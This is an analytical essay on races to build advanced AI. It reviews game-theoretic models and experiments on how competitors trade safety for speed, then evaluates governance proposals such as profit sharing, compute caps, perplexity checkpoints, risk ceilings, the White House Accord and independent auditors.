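The best policy depends on facts that nobody knows yet. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises a RAND strategy that starts from this problem. RAND recommends "Freedom of Action", which means spending money now so that the United States can choose between several strategies later. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, takes the main lesson to be that this will cost a lot.

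One of the five uncertainties RAND lists is whether a single contestant can gain a decisive advantage. If it can, and the United States thinks it could keep that advantage, acting alone may be sensible. If AI spreads too easily for anyone to stay ahead, no country can dictate terms to the rest. The other four are how close AI is to being too dangerous to build, whether people and advanced AI can coexist, whether countries can agree to hold back, and whether one country can suppress another's programme.

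Different answers favour very different policies. RAND's seven possible strategies include American dominance, joint development with China under shared control, a verified worldwide halt, and unrestricted acceleration. Another is to build self-sufficient settlements designed to survive attacks that use AI, as a last resort if everything else has failed.

A country that doesn't know whether a decisive advantage is possible can gain by keeping its options open. Suppose dominance is worth 100 to the country if a decisive advantage is possible and 20 if it is not, while cooperation is worth 20 in the first case and 100 in the second. At even odds, committing to either policy now has an expected value of 60. If the country can wait until it knows the answer, it gets 100, so keeping both policies available is worth up to 40. If there is only an even chance that the answer will come in time, keeping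 them available is worth at most 20.

If the dangerous period in AI development lasts only a few months, a government might not learn that a decisive advantage is possible until somebody already has one. Some experts think superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027 (Croxton, *‘I was seriously wrong’*, 2026). Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project told Axios that the world was on track for a "really scary status quo" (*First look*, 2026). The group's plan would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

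Some options are also hard to keep open together. To keep dominance possible, the United States has to build large data centres, protect its lead and limit China's supply of chips. But to keep cooperation possible as well, it has to persuade China that it does not intend to use these advantages for dominance. Some of RAND's suggestions, such as technology for checking whether countries are keeping an agreement, help with both. But a Chinese official who sees only the data centres and the chip controls cannot easily tell whether the United States is keeping its options open or has already chosen to race.

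## What models and experiments find about racing for advanced AI

For about a decade, economists and AI researchers have modelled how much safety contestants will give up to win a race. In most of their models, contestants can go faster by taking less care, and a disaster hurts all of them. Results still differ on whether contestants will hold back, largely because researchers make different assumptions about what the loser gets and whether the rivalry continues afterwards.

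### When the smallest lead wins everything

Most later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016. As Emery, Park and Trager (2022) describe it in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, each team starts with some level of capability and chooses how much of it to give up for safety. The team with the best remaining performance wins, however small its lead. The winner's AI then works safely with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

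Suppose full safety reduces a team's performance by one unit, and both teams know that one is 0.2 units ahead. Safe AI is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the loser. If the leader chooses a safety level of 50 per cent, the laggard can overtake it by choosing slightly less than 30 per cent. The odds of a safe outcome are then poor, but the laggard would otherwise get nothing. The leader is secure only if it cuts its own safety to 20 per cent, because the laggard then cannot overtake it even with no safety at all, but at that level the chance of disaster is 80 per cent.

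If the loser gets 50 when the winner's AI is safe, the leader can keep a safety level of 40 per cent, because the laggard would do no better by winning the whole prize at 20 per cent safety than by losing and getting half of it at 40 per cent. The chance of disaster falls to 60 per cent. With a bigger lead of 0.5 and the same payment to the loser, the leader can choose complete safety.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, looks at the moment when a contestant could launch its AI. The paper, first posted in December 2025, argues that even an enormous disaster would not make the contestants wait. Let V be the value of winning, π the probability that the AI is safe, D the loss that each side suffers in a disaster, and I the cost of launching. If the winner takes everything, the two sides can expect

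launching first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

letting the rival launch: −(1 − π)D.

The expected loss from disaster appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a contestant compares them. Launching first is better whenever πV is greater than I.

Suppose the AI is 80 per cent likely to be safe, launching costs 10 and a disaster would cost each side 500. A contestant will launch if winning is worth more than 12.5, but can expect a net gain only if winning is worth more than 137.5. Tan calls the range between the two the "suicide region". If a disaster would cost 5,000, the upper figure rises to about 1,263 and the lower one stays at 12.5. A worse disaster therefore widens the region without delaying the launch.

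Under nuclear deterrence, a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive, so it weighs the danger of attacking against peace. But in Tan's model, a contestant that waits faces the same danger from its rival's AI.

The size of the disaster cancels out only if the rival is certain to launch. If there is an even chance that the rival will launch, and nothing happens if neither side does, winning must be worth at least 75 to justify launching when the loss from a disaster is 500, and about 638 when the loss is 5,000. Tan accepts that an earlier RAND model found stable cooperation when the expected loss from misaligned AI was larger than the advantage of moving first. That model covered the decision to start racing, while Tan's covers a race in which each side already assumes that the other will go ahead.

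Contestants who think they are more careful than their rivals have another reason to hurry. If a contestant believes that its own AI is 80 per cent likely to be safe and its rival's only 70 per cent, launching first seems to save it an expected loss of 50. That is more than the cost of launching, so it would launch even if winning were worth nothing. In this case a larger disaster does affect the decision, by making the contestant launch sooner.

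Sharing the prize has the opposite effect. If the two sides split the benefits of safe AI equally, neither gains anything by launching first. In the example with a loss of 500, giving the follower about 48 per cent of the benefits is enough to delay the launch until it is worthwhile for both sides together. Tan also considers requiring the first to launch to post a bond, which it would forfeit if it launched without a safety certificate. The bond would have to be twice the loss each side would suffer, which Tan concedes nobody could afford if the loss were global ruin.

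### When the loser keeps something

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race in which the winner's advantage, W, can vary. Two countries each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause until it is safe. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − W to the loser, so the loser gets nothing when W is 1 and as much as the winner when W is 0. If a country that raced wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, which means a loss of C for both countries. A country that paused can still win, and its AI is then safe.

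Two equally capable countries each have an even chance of winning if both race or both pause. Racing against a rival that pauses raises a country's chance to 82 per cent if luck plays a small part, but only to 68 per cent if luck plays a larger part. The paper's formulas give the following thresholds for C.

| Winner's advantage (W) | Role of luck | Both race if C is below | Both pause if C is above |
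|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | Small | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 0.3 | Small | Never | 2.0 |
| 1 | Larger | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Between the two thresholds, each country wants to do whatever the other does. Both would prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but each will pause only if it trusts the other to pause too. When the winner takes everything and luck plays a small part, a catastrophe must be almost nine times as bad as victory is good before a country will pause while its rival races. With a winner's advantage of 0.3, it only needs to be twice as bad.

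When two countries are unequal, the stronger one can choose to pause while the weaker one races. Suppose the stronger country would win 88 per cent of the time if both paused, and C is 2. It does better by pausing whatever the other does, because it will probably win anyway. The weaker country does better by racing, which raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent when the stronger one pauses. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "Subversion".

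Fear of catastrophe matters in this model because a country that pauses might win, and then nobody faces the 15 per cent risk. In Tan's model, waiting only means that someone else takes the same risk. Which model is the better guide depends largely on whether a country that slows down still has a reasonable chance of finishing first or of persuading its rival to slow down too.

Roussel and colleagues argue that C is rising in practice, citing opinion polls, open letters from experts and new government safety institutes. This is fairly weak evidence of what governments would do in a close race, since a government can fund a safety institute and still refuse to fall behind. The researchers also note that their game is played only once. In a longer game, they expect countries to pause until the benefit of more safety work falls below the benefit of getting ahead.

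### Knowing who is ahead

In the 2016 model, telling contestants how far their rivals have got can increase the danger. Two bitter rivals that discover they are almost level will both cut safety, since a tiny improvement in performance could decide the race.

Emery and colleagues, who published a later version of their work in 2024, studied races in which a small lead improves the odds of winning but doesn't guarantee it. They use *decisiveness* to mean how strongly performance affects who wins. It resembles the exactness of a judge in Tullock's model and doesn't measure how long the winner's advantage lasts. In most of the cases they examined, greater decisiveness made a race more dangerous or left the danger unchanged, because a contestant gains more by cutting corners when performance has a greater effect on who wins.

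In the model, contestants who learn that they are far apart in capability spend more on safety, while those who learn that they are close spend less. The second effect is stronger when the race is highly decisive. At moderate levels of decisiveness the first is usually stronger, so public knowledge of everyone's capability usually makes the race safer. The case for secrecy therefore depends on the extreme assumption that the slightest lead guarantees victory.

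The 2016 model also assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. Emery and colleagues find that the danger grows as the losers' safety matters more, because losers tend to be the weaker contestants, who take fewer precautions, and because each contestant can rely on the others to be careful.

### Companies with profits to lose

Unlike these models, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives rivals a future in which they could reward restraint or punish recklessness. Two companies earn profits as long as no disaster occurs, and neither ever wins outright. At every moment, each chooses how fast to develop AI, from a complete stop to full speed. A *safety threshold*, representing the state of safety research and of the institutions that deal with AI, rises steadily, but more slowly than AI develops at full speed.

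There is no danger while the more advanced company's AI is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would end both companies' profits. The companies can *race*, always going at full speed, or *pace* themselves. When neither company is ahead, pacing means advancing only as fast as safety does.

A company's profit rises with its own capability and falls, by less, with its rival's. Suppose a year of full-speed research adds 20 percentage points to a company's profit growth and takes 10 from its rival's. Safety advances at half of full speed, and the companies discount future profits at 15 per cent a year. For simplicity, suppose also that the danger is the same however far AI is above the threshold.

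If both companies race, their profits grow by 10 per cent a year until there is a disaster, compared with 5 per cent a year without danger if both pace. Pacing together is therefore better for both when the risk of disaster from racing is more than 5 per cent a year. But a company that slows down while its rival races loses 10 percentage points of growth and gets nothing in return. A leader facing a rival that always races will slow down only if the risk is more than 10 per cent a year, and then only until the rival catches up.

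These two figures separate the three regions of risk. The table gives the value of each policy in years of current profit.

| Yearly danger when racing | Both pace | Both race | What is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 10 | 12.5 | Racing, but not lasting restraint |
| 7% | 10 | 8.3 | Either racing or pacing |
| 12% | 10 | 5.9 | Pacing, but not a policy of always racing |

In the general model, let α be the effect of a company's own progress on its profit, β the effect of its rival's progress, and g the safe speed as a share of full speed. The boundaries are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. If the danger varies, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with an *effective hazard*, the constant danger that would make racing equally costly.

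In the middle region, the companies can sustain restraint if each paces as long as the other does and threatens to race forever if the other ever races. As in a repeated Tullock contest, the threat works only if both sides expect restraint. Otherwise both race, although they would be better off pacing.

Restraint can also become impossible if it starts too late. Suppose the yearly danger is 7 per cent and both companies have already passed the safety threshold. If they stop, they lose growth and remain in danger until safety catches up. If that would take longer than about 20 months, both do better by racing on.

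Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain because the companies give up less growth. If safety advanced at 80 per cent of full speed, the boundaries would fall from 5 and 10 per cent to 2 and 4 per cent. Patience also helps if the danger increases as AI moves further ahead of safety, because a patient company cares more about the later, more dangerous years.

This is the opposite of what McBride and Skaperdas found for wars in which the winner permanently removes its rival. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company that falls behind keeps earning profits and can try to catch up, so there is no final victory to fight for. The model's more hopeful result therefore applies only if the race is not decisive.

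The companies also count only their own losses. They willingly race when the risk of disaster is 3 per cent a year, or about one in four over a decade. People who would suffer the disaster without sharing the profits might find that risk far too high. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if companies gave some weight to the harm to society.

### Why hidden progress weakens restraint

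In an extension of the model, each company sees the other's progress only after a fixed delay, when the new AI goes into use. A company that secretly races during this delay gets ahead before its rival can respond, and the rival never closes the gap, even if it then races forever.

The companies can tolerate a longer delay when the danger is greater. In the example, pacing can last with a delay of up to 4.7 years if the yearly danger is 7 per cent, about a year if it is 5.5 per cent, and about ten weeks if it is 5.1 per cent. The delay doesn't matter if the danger is above the upper boundary, and no amount of openness will produce lasting restraint if it is below the lower one. Secrecy is therefore most damaging when the companies only slightly prefer pacing to racing.

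Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance by letting outside evaluators track it. Information is more useful when a company can punish a rival for speeding up. That isn't possible in the 2016 model, where information can be dangerous, since each team chooses its safety level once and can't respond to what its rival does later.

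### How much of the speed comes from the prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) numerically models a race between three AI companies during the *takeoff period*, which runs from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides how much of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable. A catastrophe caused by any of them destroys what all three have at stake.

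If there is no catastrophe, one company wins a commercial prize worth half of the industry's total value. Finishing early improves a company's chances of winning. A company that finishes a year before two rivals that are level with each other wins 55 per cent of the time.

| Situation | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
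| The prize no longer rewards speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule sets everyone's speed | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The figures in the first row are assumptions. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Gan assumed that racing companies would spend half of their computing power on capability, then set how strongly the prize rewards speed so that they would choose to spend that much. The model therefore calculates how much slower the same companies would go under different incentives, and doesn't predict that a race would last 18 months. The common rule is the one best for the companies themselves, without counting the interests of customers or the public.

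In the model, a company accepts another month of delay if the delay reduces cumulative hazard enough. Under the common rule, the reduction must be at least 0.25 points to make up for getting the profits later. (A point is 0.01 of cumulative hazard, or about one percentage point of probability when the total is small.) A racing company requires a reduction of 8.3 points: the same 0.25 for the later profits, 0.5 because it counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates, and 7.5 because a delay reduces its chance of winning the prize.

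How much of the extra danger is attributed to the prize depends on the order in which the two causes are removed. If the prize stops rewarding speed first, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 12 per cent, which is 91 per cent of the way to its level under the common rule. If each company first has to count all of the danger it creates, the chance falls from 75 to 33 per cent, and removing the contest for the prize then accounts for the remaining 39 per cent of the improvement.

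| Share of the extra danger due to the contest | Racing carries a 75% risk | Racing carries a 25% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Contest removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two | 65% | 44% |

The order matters because each cause strengthens the other. A company that ignores two thirds of the danger it creates acts as if every benefit of speed, including a better chance of winning the prize, were three times as large. At the lower level of risk, the shared hazard explains more than half of the extra danger on average.

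More companies make the race faster, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 53 per cent with two companies to 81 per cent with four. Restraint by a single company reduces the risk by only about a quarter as much as a common rule would. If one of the three slows to the common-rule pace, the others cut their research share only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent.

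More surprisingly, if every company open-sourced its findings about AI capabilities immediately, all of them would slow to the common-rule pace without being told to. Immediate publication would continually reset the race by removing any lead as soon as it appeared, so speed would no longer help any company win the prize. Each company's research would also move the whole industry forward, so the company would weigh the full danger against the full benefit.

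Real open-source releases don't meet these conditions. Companies publish after a delay and keep some research private, which restores part of the incentive to race. The model also leaves out the help that publication would give foreign competitors. The result is therefore stronger evidence that private leads cause racing than it is that today's open-source releases would stop it.

Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. He concludes that it will not slow the race, because each company gains as much from speed as before. Even if the Accord led companies to raise the share of computing power they use for safety from 5 to 25 per cent, they would respond by also putting more into capability. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 per cent, compared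 with 4 per cent if a common rule limited their speed as well. But the model does not include the audits, so it can't show whether an auditor would catch a dangerous system in time.

The model's numbers depend heavily on its assumptions. If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, or the risk from racing is below about 12 per cent, no reward for speed makes companies choose the assumed 50 per cent. Surveys of AI researchers give median risk estimates of 5 to 10 per cent, though not specifically for a full-speed race. The model also assumes that the danger ends when the takeoff does. Its main lesson, that a rule for all companies achieves more than one company's restraint, is more credible than its specific estimates in months.

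### People in a simulated AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the decisions of 338 people who played an online race for money. Each player took the role of a company competing against one other. In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The player who had gone further by the end won 100 points, and tied players split them.

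Players also earned a few points each round, and always earned more by choosing Unsafe. At the end, the winner could suffer a setback that wiped out all her earnings. The probability of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which she had chosen Unsafe, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group, if she had always chosen it. The loser faced no such risk.

A single unsafe move could greatly increase a player's score. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and both players always choose Safe. Each gets 9 points along the way and half of the prize, for a total of 59. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, she wins the whole prize and has about 110 points before any setback. Even in the group with the highest risk, her chance of a setback is 10 per cent, so she can expect about 99.

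The experiment did not confirm the researchers' preregistered predictions. Participants behaved about equally safely whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 per cent, and their general attitude to risk, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices. The researchers later added the group with a 10 per cent maximum. This group chose Unsafe somewhat more often than the others, according to the paper's statistical tables, but the difference is reversed in one figure caption.

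Among the other patterns the researchers examined, the rival's last move best predicted what a player would do. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about twice as high if the rival had just chosen it. Players who were behind also seemed more willing to take risks, which gave the paper its title.

The evidence that falling behind prompts unsafe choices is much less solid. In the most detailed analysis, being one step further ahead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but only when both players had just chosen Safe. That result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the researchers left out each player's first move (p = 0.113). When a player had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. Unsafe moves also put a player ahead, so the effect of position is hard to separate from the effect of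 the player's earlier habits. It is therefore safer to conclude that people responded to a rival's unsafe choices with their own than that falling behind led them to choose Unsafe.

### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven language models, each playing against copies of itself. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano did so 17 per cent of the time, Anthropic's two Claude models 22 and 33 per cent, and Google's three Gemini models between 73 and 83 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average at 54 per cent, but behaved differently. People responded mainly to the rival's last move, whereas no single factor explained much of what GPT-5.4-nano did.

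The researchers tested the effect of falling behind in races between three, four or five copies of a model. With no special instructions, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 per cent of the time when it was leading and 33 per cent when it was last. When the instructions described the company's executive as a keen risk-taker, it chose Unsafe more often when leading (63 per cent) than when last (50 per cent). This may only be because copies that had taken more risks were more likely to be in front. GPT-5.4-nano, without special instructions, chose Unsafe about 85 per cent of the time whatever its position.

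Instructions of this kind affected the models far more than position did. In the models tested across the full range, changing the described executive from very cautious to very daring raised unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. A company that used AI agents to make such decisions could therefore get very different behaviour by rewriting a sentence in their instructions. People's own attitudes to risk were almost unrelated to how they played.

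It is also unclear how well language models follow the game. When Pham and colleagues questioned a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, about the rules and the state of play, it recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out how a move would change the race only 22 per cent of the time. That model wasn't one of the seven, and larger models may do better. The researchers treat all their findings as exploratory and limited to the models and instructions they tested.

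### Many rounds, one prize

Both experiments have about nine rounds, but these rounds don't offer the protection of repeated contests. The small payments in each round add up to about 20 points at most in a typical race, while the final prize is 100. Progress also carries over in full, so a player who loses half a step in the first round is still half a step behind at the end unless she takes a risk or her rival slows down. In the repeated laboratory contests described earlier, each round had its own prize and the players started level again.

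The rounds let players respond to each other, and they mostly responded by copying unsafe moves. But a player who stayed safe and lost could not win the prize back in a later race against the same rival. The experiments therefore measure how people and language models behave during one long race. They do not test whether these players would take more care if the prize were divided among the rounds and no one started a round ahead.

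Gan's companies also compete for one final prize. Of the models here, only Fudenberg and Koh's gives the contestants a continuing income that they could lose through recklessness. It is also the only one in which self-interested rivals can stay restrained by threatening to race later. It still has no rounds or resets, and a company that gets ahead in secret keeps its lead. Its companies are protected because the one behind stays in business and can respond.

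## Whether AI rivalry can be given rounds, caps and referees

Several proposals would make the race to transformative AI more like a bounded contest. Sharing the winner's gains would cap the stakes, and limits on computing power would cap the effort. Checkpoints would divide the race into rounds, and auditors would act as referees. The proposals depend on each other, since a checkpoint is useless if nobody can tell who has passed it.

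### Sharing the winner's gains

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed a *windfall clause*, in which an AI company promises to give away a large share of its profits if they become enormous, for example more than 1 per cent of the world's economic output. That is now over $1 trillion a year, far more than any company has ever earned, so the promise costs a company nothing unless it succeeds on a huge scale.

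The original clause was meant to benefit the public, but giving the money to the loser would calm the race more. In Tullock's model, two equal rivals for a prize of 100 each spend 25. If the winner gives 30 to charity, each spends 17.5. If the 30 goes to the loser instead, each spends 10, as in the earlier example of a divided prize.

Some later versions do share the gains between the rivals. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) describes the clause as an equal split between the leader and the follower. The split may have to be almost exactly equal if a disaster would be severe. In Tan's model, the follower's share has to rise from about 48 to 49.8 per cent if each side's loss from a disaster would be 5,000 instead of 500.

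A winner can share money more easily than power. A government that had gained military dominance could pay its rival generously and still dominate it. A promise to share also has to hold after one side has won. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first outside investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to its nonprofit parent. It dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025, by which time investors valued the company at about $500 billion.

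Kapelko objects that a windfall clause needs someone with the power to enforce it, and no world government exists. He proposes a voluntary matchmaker instead. It would charge a fee for each deal it arranged between AI companies to share computing power or data, and would spend the money on safety research. Its only sanction would be to exclude companies that bypassed it.

For example, a deal might be worth 20 to each company, less a fee of 4. Two companies that dealt directly would save the fee but be excluded from later deals, each worth 16 after the fee. In Kapelko's model, exclusion deters them if the chance of another deal is above 20 per cent. It would not deter a company that expects to win the whole race before the next deal. The scheme also fails if too much of the research it pays for makes AI more capable as well as safer, which Kapelko acknowledges is a common problem.

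### Limits on computing power

AI companies need computing power, or *compute*, to train models, run experiments and serve customers. Like Formula 1's cap on team budgets, a limit on compute restricts effort without making the prize less tempting.

One approach is to limit or regulate each *training run*, the computation that produces a model. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for example, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. About 32,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, working at 40 per cent of their peak speed, can perform that many operations in three months.

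Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that in December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A cap at that level would not have restricted most of them. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that this is a problem for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters of chips, because smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be able to produce dangerous AI.

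A reply to that post notes that Kaplan's statement covered most of the models, not all, so Anthropic's strongest ones may have used more compute. The disclosure also concerns the compute needed to train a model once its makers know how. Finding better methods takes many experiments, so a limit on a company's total research compute could still slow it down.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a limit of this kind. Each company would log all its computing work and publish the share used to make AI more capable. In the paper's example, that share falls from 66 to 20 per cent, and 51 per cent of the company's compute serves customers.

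How much this would slow research depends on how much research needs compute. If quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research, as Gan assumes in his recent work on pacing, the cut would reduce research to about 55 per cent of its previous speed. But Gan also assumes that a company's total compute doubles every six months. After about ten months, 20 per cent of the new total would equal 66 per cent of the old one. The company would then be doing research about as fast as it was just before the cap, though still more slowly than it would have been without one.

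The cap also requires defining which research makes AI more capable. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that experts can apply consistently and that companies can't escape by relabelling their work. Counting everything a company does would meet both conditions, but it would restrict safety research and service to customers. So they exempt some activities and, in doubtful cases, would rather count too much than too little.

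Dean and Larsen concede that their basic reporting system would fail against companies determined to cheat. They think extra auditing could keep the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of all a company's compute, a company with a 20 per cent limit could secretly use 26 per cent. Under Gan's assumption, this would make its research about 14 per cent faster.

### Checkpoints between rounds

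In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes that companies agree on a series of limits on their models, based partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Lower perplexity generally means a more capable model. No company would cross a limit until researchers had reached a specified safety milestone, such as a better way of monitoring AI than reading its written reasoning.

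Such a checkpoint could also reset the competition. If the leader reaches a limit six months before its rival and the milestone takes another eight months, both start the next stage at the same time. If the milestone takes only four months, the leader keeps two months of its lead. It may keep more if it uses the wait to buy chips or find better training methods. Each stage could also have its own prize, because companies could earn money from the models allowed at that stage.

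A leader waiting at the limit gains if the checkpoint opens early, while a follower gains from delay. Neither can be trusted to decide when the milestone has been met, so the rounds need a referee.

They also need a measure that can be compared across companies. AI models read text in pieces called tokens, and companies usually calculate perplexity per token. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) objects that Anthropic divides words into more tokens than OpenAI does, which makes its figures look lower. If two models predict a word equally well, with a total score of 1.4, the one that splits it into two tokens scores 0.7 per token, while the one that splits it into 2.5 on average scores 0.56. Companies could solve this by scoring the same text per character.

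Another weakness is harder to fix. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea of shared measures but points out that this one covers only the first stage of training. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company that had reached the limit could keep improving its models through that stage.

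The rounds might also be very short. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Pachocki expects important new capabilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68 on this scale. A drop that size would have taken 11 months at the old rate and takes less than seven weeks at the new one. Safety researchers would struggle to reach a serious milestone in that time, so companies would spend much of their time waiting, and a company that ignored the limit would gain a lot.

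In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic (2026) proposes principles for AI legislation. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, they include a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Karpf questions whether the industry should police itself, and whether Amodei should have so much influence over the rules when his company is winning. A common speed limit can protect a leader, much as a spending limit can protect an incumbent politician. But the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably to Amodei's first essay on pacing, and they would have little reason to if they thought it would only preserve Anthropic's lead.

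### Ceilings on risk

A cap can also apply directly to risk. The AI Futures Project has proposed capping the risk of existential catastrophe that each company creates at 1 per cent a month, as judged by outside assessors. One company at the cap would create a risk of about 11 per cent over a year, and three would together create about 30 per cent. A cap on each company therefore protects the public less as more companies join the race.

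*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines whether companies could respect a ceiling like this without letting a foreign rival overtake them. The AI Futures Project estimates that the closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading companies stopped. Gan therefore allows development to take 30 months, a year longer than at full speed.

In his scenario, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows without new safety research, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. If a company put all its compute into safety, each halving would take 2.9 months and the whole task about 17 months. If safety research were only half that productive, the task would take more than 30 months, and no plan could meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

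A company can make the task easier by doing safety research first. In Gan's scenario, its compute quadruples in a year, so after a year's delay it can follow its original path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and use the spare compute for more safety research. Even if safety research is only just productive enough for this plan to work, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 8 per cent. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value they would have received from the service over five years.

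These figures are the AI Futures Project's judgements. Nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes, which also makes a cap hard to enforce. Gan compares what an inspector would have to observe under several rules.

| Rule | Example | What an inspector has to observe |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares of compute | 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | How the company classifies its compute, and what it publishes |
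| Pause | All compute serves customers | That no compute trains or improves models |
| Delay on AI used for research | Research uses only models from nine months earlier | Which model the researchers use |
| Risk ceiling | 1% a month | The danger itself |

A risk ceiling limits the danger directly, but two honest assessors could disagree widely about whether a company has exceeded it. A rule about which model a company's researchers may use limits the danger only indirectly. An inspector can verify compliance with it more easily, though, so it may be the better rule for a referee who has to justify a penalty.

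### Sharing discoveries

Companies could also stop leads from accumulating by publishing what they learn. In Gan's earlier model, immediate publication slowed the race as much as a common speed limit did. But publication would also help everyone outside the agreement. backslashN describes Plan A, a scheme that accepts this drawback because inspectors would monitor every cluster large enough to use the discoveries. That protection disappears if better methods let small clusters do the same work.

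So far companies have been more willing to publish their scores than their methods. Publishing scores makes it easier to see who is ahead, but it doesn't help anyone catch up. Pachocki writes that releasing OpenAI's perplexity figures shows competitors more clearly where the company stands, but that the need for shared safety measures outweighs this. Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's figures.

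### The White House Accord

The United States took a first step toward a referee on 29 September 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a one-page pact with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. The pact refers only vaguely to future laws. President Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing, while Amodei called it only "a start".

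The accord itself had no dates, but in December the companies agreed to some, which are listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is due to form a team to monitor safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls. It also aims to have an independent board committee meet by then to review its compliance.

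These commitments are voluntary, and the accord sets no penalties and no deadline for the auditors to finish. Each company hires its own auditor and writes its own standards. Formula 1 teams hire auditors too, but the FIA writes the rules and can punish the teams. An AI auditor who finds a serious problem can tell the company, but the accord gives nobody the power to make the company act.

The government is also an awkward referee because it wants one side to win. The White House wrote in its 2025 AI plan that "America is in a race to achieve global dominance" in the technology (quoted in Wilson Center, *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*, 2026). In June 2026 Trump signed an order that lets the government examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release, if their developers agree. Newsday (2026) reported that he had postponed an earlier ceremony over concerns that a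 similar policy could weaken America's technological lead.

The government then kept the details of this voluntary scheme private, according to Nolan (2026). In a September letter published by ARI (2026), a coalition of advocates urged Trump to release them. Rivals can't easily accept a referee's decisions as fair if they don't know the rules, and the public can't check whether the referee has favoured anyone.

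### Inspectors inside the companies

Outside evaluators have begun to work inside AI companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive access to the company. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

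This is a reasonable concern in a race, and METR was free to disclose that there were redactions. But readers have to take its conclusions partly on trust. A referee's report that everyone could check would give away some of the leader's advantage, so the leader has a reason to oppose it.

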